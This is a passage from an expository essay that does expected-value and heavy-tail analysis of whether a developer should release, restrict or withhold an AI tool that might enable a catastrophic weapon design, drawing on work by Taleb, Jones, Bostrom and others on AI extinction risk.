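If the disaster is more likely than that, it accounts for most of the expected harm. Otherwise, everyday failures do. Better data on everyday failures would make the $100 million more accurate but would barely improve the estimate of *p*. A record without disasters doesn't help much either, since ten such years show, with 95% confidence, only that *p* is below about 26% a year. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million years.

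A low best guess for *p* doesn't show that everyday failures dominate, because expected harm depends on the average of all the values *p* might have, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who is 99% sure that the disaster is impossible but allows a 1% chance that *p* is one in 10,000 has an average of one in a million, which is the break-even point. If someone thinks five values are equally likely (one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 10 million), their middle guess is one in 100,000. But their average is about one in 4,500, which gives an expected harm of $22 billion a year.

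### Changing each factor by ten

| Change to the base case | Everyday failures | Rare disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.1 billion | $10 billion | $10.1 billion |
| An everyday factor is ten times higher | $1 billion | $10 billion | $11 billion |
| An everyday factor is ten times lower | $0.01 billion | $10 billion | $10.01 billion |
| A disaster factor is ten times higher | $0.1 billion | $100 billion | $100.1 billion |
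| A disaster factor is ten times lower | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| People use the tool ten times as much for everything | $1 billion | $100 billion | $101 billion |

A tenfold error in the everyday column changes the total by at most 9%. The same error in any factor in the disaster column changes the total about tenfold, because the formula multiplies those factors together. But some factors could be further off than others. A developer can count design requests, so *N* is unlikely to be off by a factor of ten. The chance *u* can't exceed 1, so its assumed value is too low by at most a factor of ten.

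The loss *L* could be much larger. If the disaster killed all 8 billion people, with each life valued at $10 million, the loss would be $80,000 trillion, or 800 times the base case. The break-even probability would then be about one in 800 million a year.

The most uncertain factors are *h* and *d*. If no cheap, simple and hugely destructive technology exists, *h* is zero for this kind of disaster. If one does exist and the materials are easy to buy, *d* could be close to 1, as in Wentworth's story. Increasing *d* from 0.001 to 1 raises the yearly chance of disaster to about 10%, and if nobody catches the hazard either, the chance is 63%. Proportionally, most of the increase in risk from the base case to the garage warhead therefore comes from how much easier it is to turn a design into a weapon.

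### Discoveries that count only once

Since a second release of the same design adds little harm, the relevant number for an irreversible discovery is the chance that it has happened at least once. If the expected number of releases is *λ* and they are independent, then:

**expected harm = (1 − e^(−λ)) × L**

When *λ* is small, this is almost the same as *λ* × *L*, so simple multiplication works in the base case. When *λ* is large, multiplication greatly overstates the expected loss. If *λ* is 0.1 a year, the expected number of releases over 50 years is 5, and multiplying gives an expected loss of $500 trillion from a disaster that can cost only $100 trillion. The correct figure is about $99 trillion, since the chance of at least one release is 99.3%.

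The size of *λ* also affects which precautions are worth taking. If *λ* is 5, reducing the hazard rate tenfold lowers the chance of release from 99.3% to 39%. If *λ* is 50, the same reduction lowers it only from nearly 100% to 99.3%, so a developer can do more good by helping to restrict materials or prepare a defence.

Dependence between uses makes losses from everyday failures vary more from year to year without changing their average, as with the insurer whose customers all rely on one model. For an irreversible discovery, it changes the average too. Suppose ten dangerous designs get past everyone, each with a 10% chance of becoming a weapon. If the designs are all different and their chances are independent, the chance of at least one weapon is 65%. If all ten are copies of one design, and the only uncertainty is whether anybody can get a key material, the chance is 10%. Expected harm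 falls from $65 trillion to $10 trillion, although each design still has a 10% chance of becoming a weapon. In the base case this effect is negligible, because disasters are so unlikely that even independent ones would hardly ever happen in the same year.

A simple estimate can instead be too low if the links of the chain depend on each other. Suppose 90% of designs are familiar, with one hazard per million designs, and reviewers miss 10% of the hazards. The other 10% of designs are novel, with 100 hazards per million, and reviewers miss 90% of them. Multiplying the average hazard rate by the average chance of a miss gives about two unnoticed hazards per million designs. The true figure is about nine, because most hazards occur in the designs that reviewers understand least.

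### Heavy tails and past averages

The base case gives every disaster the same cost, but real losses vary. The Pareto distribution that roughly fits the costs of nuclear accidents has a general form, in which *m* is the smallest loss and the exponent *a* determines how quickly larger losses become rare:

**P(loss > x) = (m/x)^a**

A smaller *a* means a heavier tail. To find the mean, start with *m*, which every loss reaches, and add up the chances of exceeding each larger amount:

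**mean = m + ∫ₘ^∞ (m/x)^a dx = m + m/(a − 1) = a/(a − 1) × m**

This works only if *a* is greater than 1, because otherwise the mean is infinite. The table assumes a minimum loss of $1 million, and its last column caps losses at $100 trillion.

| Exponent *a* | Median loss | Mean loss | Share of expected loss from losses above $1 billion | Mean with a cap of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.4 million | $2 million | 0.1% | $2 million |
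| 1.5 | $1.6 million | $3 million | 3% | $3 million |
| 1.1 | $1.9 million | $11 million | 50% | $9.4 million |
| 1 | $2 million | Infinite | All | $19 million |
| 0.55 (as for nuclear accidents) | $3.5 million | Infinite | All | $8.8 billion |

A typical loss is about the same size whether the exponent is 2 or 1.1, but the mean is more than five times as high with 1.1. Someone who saw only typical losses could hardly tell which exponent applied.

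Past averages usually understate the mean for the same reason. With an exponent of 1.1, only about one loss in 2,000 exceeds $1 billion, but these losses make up half of the expected total. A record of 300 losses has an 86% chance of containing none this large, in which case its average would be around $5.5 million, half the true mean. The few records that do contain one can have averages that are far too high. *The Technical Incerto Collection* (2020), a book on heavy tails by the former trader Nassim Taleb, similarly states that 92% of observations fall below the true mean in the distribution behind the "80/20" rule.

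Taleb recommends estimating the exponent from all the losses and putting it into the formula for the mean. This uses the small losses to estimate how quickly large ones become rare. It is better than averaging the losses, but it is unreliable when the exponent is close to 1. With 100 losses and a true exponent of 1.1, the estimate could easily be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.3, so the calculated mean could be anywhere from $4 million to infinity. The method also assumes that small and large losses follow the same pattern. If the worst losses come from new weapons, data on losses from misleading medical answers will be of little use for estimating the tail.

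Real losses have a limit. A company can't lose more than it is worth, and a war can't kill more people than are alive. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) point out in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* that any such cap makes the mean finite. They prefer a gradual limit to an abrupt one like the table's, where the probability of losses changes suddenly at the cap.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, analyzed 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties. Without a cap on casualties, the data suggested an infinite mean. Capping casualties per conflict at the world population made the mean finite, but it was still at least 1.5 times the average of past conflicts.

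The worst loss so far is a poor choice of cap. Taleb gives the example of an engineer who builds flood defences to match the highest flood on record, even though that flood exceeded the previous record. The choice of cap matters a great deal when the tail is as heavy as that of nuclear accidents, but hardly at all when the tail exponent is 2.

### Benefits and the alternatives to release

A tool's expected value also includes what people gain from it. Suppose each of the trillion uses is worth 10 cents more to the user than the next best way of doing the same thing. The yearly benefit is then $100 billion, and the tool's expected value in the base case is about $90 billion.

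The developer could also restrict the tool by checking users and blocking some requests. Assume that this cuts uses and benefits by 30% and the chance of disaster by 90%. Withholding the tool brings neither benefit nor harm.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Open release | Restricted release | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $90 billion | $69 billion | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −$0.1 billion | $60 billion | 0 |
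| 1 in 100 | −$900 billion | −$30 billion | 0 |

With these numbers, open release has the highest expected value if the yearly chance of disaster, *p*, is below about one in 3,000. Restricted release is best between one in 3,000 and one in 140, and withholding the tool is best above that. A tenfold error in *p* could therefore change the choice between open and restricted release, while everyday failures hardly affect it.

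Withholding a tool prevents only harm that would not happen anyway. If a rival releases a similar model six months later, the developer prevents six months of everyday failures but may only postpone an irreversible discovery. The delay is more valuable if defenders use the time to prepare, as in Project Glasswing.

People can also die for lack of a technology. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching a superhuman AI to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day. In the simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average without the AI and 1,400 years if it succeeds and medicine can stop ageing. If *x* is the chance that the AI kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when:

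**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%**

If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive today, and the calculation ignores how the extra years would be distributed. A higher average also doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable, since nearly everyone would lose the life they have for a small chance of a very long one. In later versions, Bostrom lets safety improve over time and finds that when the initial risk is high, it is often best to wait, usually for less than ten years. A tool that answers questions would probably bring smaller benefits, but a world without it has risks too.

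### Jones's models of growth and extinction

In the base case, a dollar counts the same whoever receives it. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Charles Jones, 2023) uses economic models to examine what happens when extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. The risk aversion coefficient *γ* measures how fast this value falls. If a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when *γ* is 1, a quarter as much when *γ* is 2, and an eighth as much when *γ* is 3.

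In the first model, society chooses how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate *g* of 10% a year but has a yearly chance *δ* of killing everyone. Society should continue until:

**value of a year of life, in years of consumption = g/δ**

At that point, the expected loss of life from running the AI slightly longer equals the gain from growth. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption per person. If *δ* is 1%, then *g*/*δ* is 10, so society should run the AI until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption.

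With *γ* = 1, that takes 40 years, over which consumption rises 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. With *γ* = 2, the value of life rises faster, so society should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If *δ* is 2%, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is less than the current value of life, so society should never start the AI at any of these levels of risk aversion. Jones made up both values of *δ*, so the useful result is how strongly the decision depends on *δ*.

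In the second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting if growth would otherwise be 2% a year.

| Risk aversion *γ* | Growth rises to 10% | Growth rises to 10% and death rates halve | Consumption becomes infinite at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

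When *γ* is above 1, there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life, so if *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because extra years of life are the same kind of benefit that extinction takes away.

The acceptable extinction risk also falls quickly if the benefit is smaller. In Jones's model with *γ* = 2, an AI that raised growth from 2% to 2.1%, without saving lives, would justify a risk of about 0.2%. That is closer to what people might expect from an ordinary useful tool. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), Houlden's extension of Jones's model, adds growth without AI and the option of pausing while safety improves. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk.

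Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found much stricter limits. With *γ* = 1.5, growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 0.28%. With *γ* = 2, it is about 0.001%. But their figures fit a starting level of consumption about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. With *γ* = 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six years in Jones's model. Their strictest limits therefore depend on a value of life far higher than people's own choices about risk suggest.

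Attitudes to risk matter less for the disaster in the base case, which doesn't kill everyone. Suppose it halves everyone's consumption for two years, a loss of about one year of output. That loss is about 1.4 times as bad as a simple dollar count implies if *γ* = 1, twice as bad if *γ* = 2 and three times as bad if *γ* = 3. At *γ* = 3, the highest chance of disaster at which open release beats withholding falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 3,000. This threefold drop is substantial but much smaller than the uncertainty about *h* and *d*.

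In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones considered paying to make AI safer, rather than only accepting or refusing it. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. In the baseline, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, without counting future generations. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of them.

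### Expected value and the worst case

Someone who judges each option only by its worst outcome would withhold the tool in the base case, because open and restricted release can both end in a $100 trillion disaster and withholding can't. They would do so even if the chance of disaster were one in a trillion. This rule avoids any dispute about probabilities, but under it, cutting the chance of disaster by 90% makes no difference to whether a developer should release the tool. The rule may not give a clear answer once we consider everything that could go wrong in a world without the tool.

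Worst-case thinking is more useful for designing safeguards. Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns that people conflate several reasons for assuming the worst. One good reason is that an attacker will look for a safeguard's weakest point. Another, which a commenter on the essay mentioned, is that the worst case is often much easier to reason about than realistic cases, as it was for the physicists who ruled out igniting the atmosphere. Neither reason implies that the worst outcome is likely, or that a developer should ignore a tool's benefits when deciding whether to release it.

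Maximising expected output can justify repeatedly risking a permanent loss. Suppose each new model has a 1% chance of ending civilisation and otherwise raises world output by 5%. Every release increases expected output, which after 100 releases is 48 times today's level, but civilisation has only a 37% chance of surviving that long. Jones's models partly correct for this, because the great wealth gained if civilisation survives counts for less when *γ* is above 1. For cases without a reliable estimate, Taleb recommends the stricter rule of taking risks only when the maximum loss is bounded.

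A compromise is to set a limit on the chance of disaster and choose the option with the highest expected value among those that meet it. With a limit of one in 50,000 a year, the developer in the base case would have to restrict the tool, because the chance of disaster is one in 10,000 with open release and one in 100,000 with restricted release. Obeying the limit costs $21 billion a year in expected value, so people can debate whether the extra safety is worth that much.

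### Should tiny probabilities decide?

Expected value also shares a weakness with worst-case reasoning, because anyone can make a disaster dominate the calculation by assuming a large enough loss. A loss of $10 trillion trillion with a chance of one in 1,000 trillion a year has the same expected harm as the disaster in the base case. Nobody could have evidence for a probability that small, and it seems wrong for such a number to outweigh injuries and losses that people can measure.

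In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley reject, as a basis for government policy, the argument that preventing catastrophe matters above all because of the vast number of people who might live in the future. That argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which democratic governments can't impose. Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Their approach works when the risk to people now living is reasonably large, but it doesn't support an argument that relies on a probability of one in 1,000 trillion.

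Jones's results show that spending on safeguards doesn't always pass a cost-benefit test. If the risk of extinction over ten years is 0.1% instead of 1%, and the other baseline assumptions stay the same, the best amount to spend is zero. A 0.1% risk over ten years is about one in 10,000 a year, the same as the chance of disaster in the base case. Spending would still be worthwhile if a safeguard were cheap or unusually effective, such as an automatic review that stops most dangerous designs.

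If a regulator ignores probabilities below some threshold, it should apply that threshold to the total risk from all developers. Otherwise, the result depends on how the risk is divided. If 1,000 developers each ignore a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing a disaster, their combined chance is about one in 1,000 a year.

A better test is whether someone can describe how the disaster would happen and what evidence would make it more or less likely. If nobody can, releasing the tool is like dropping the pencil in Ord and colleagues' reply. The fusion story partly passes this test because researchers can investigate most of its steps, though nobody knows whether a suitable design exists.

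Better evidence can be worth a lot when a decision depends on a poorly founded probability. Suppose the yearly chance of disaster is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. If the developer can't find out which, it should restrict the tool, for an expected value of about $65 billion a year. If research could settle the question first, the developer would restrict the tool in the dangerous case and release it openly in the safe one, raising the expected value to $79 billion a year. The research would therefore be worth up to $14 billion for each year that the decision lasts.
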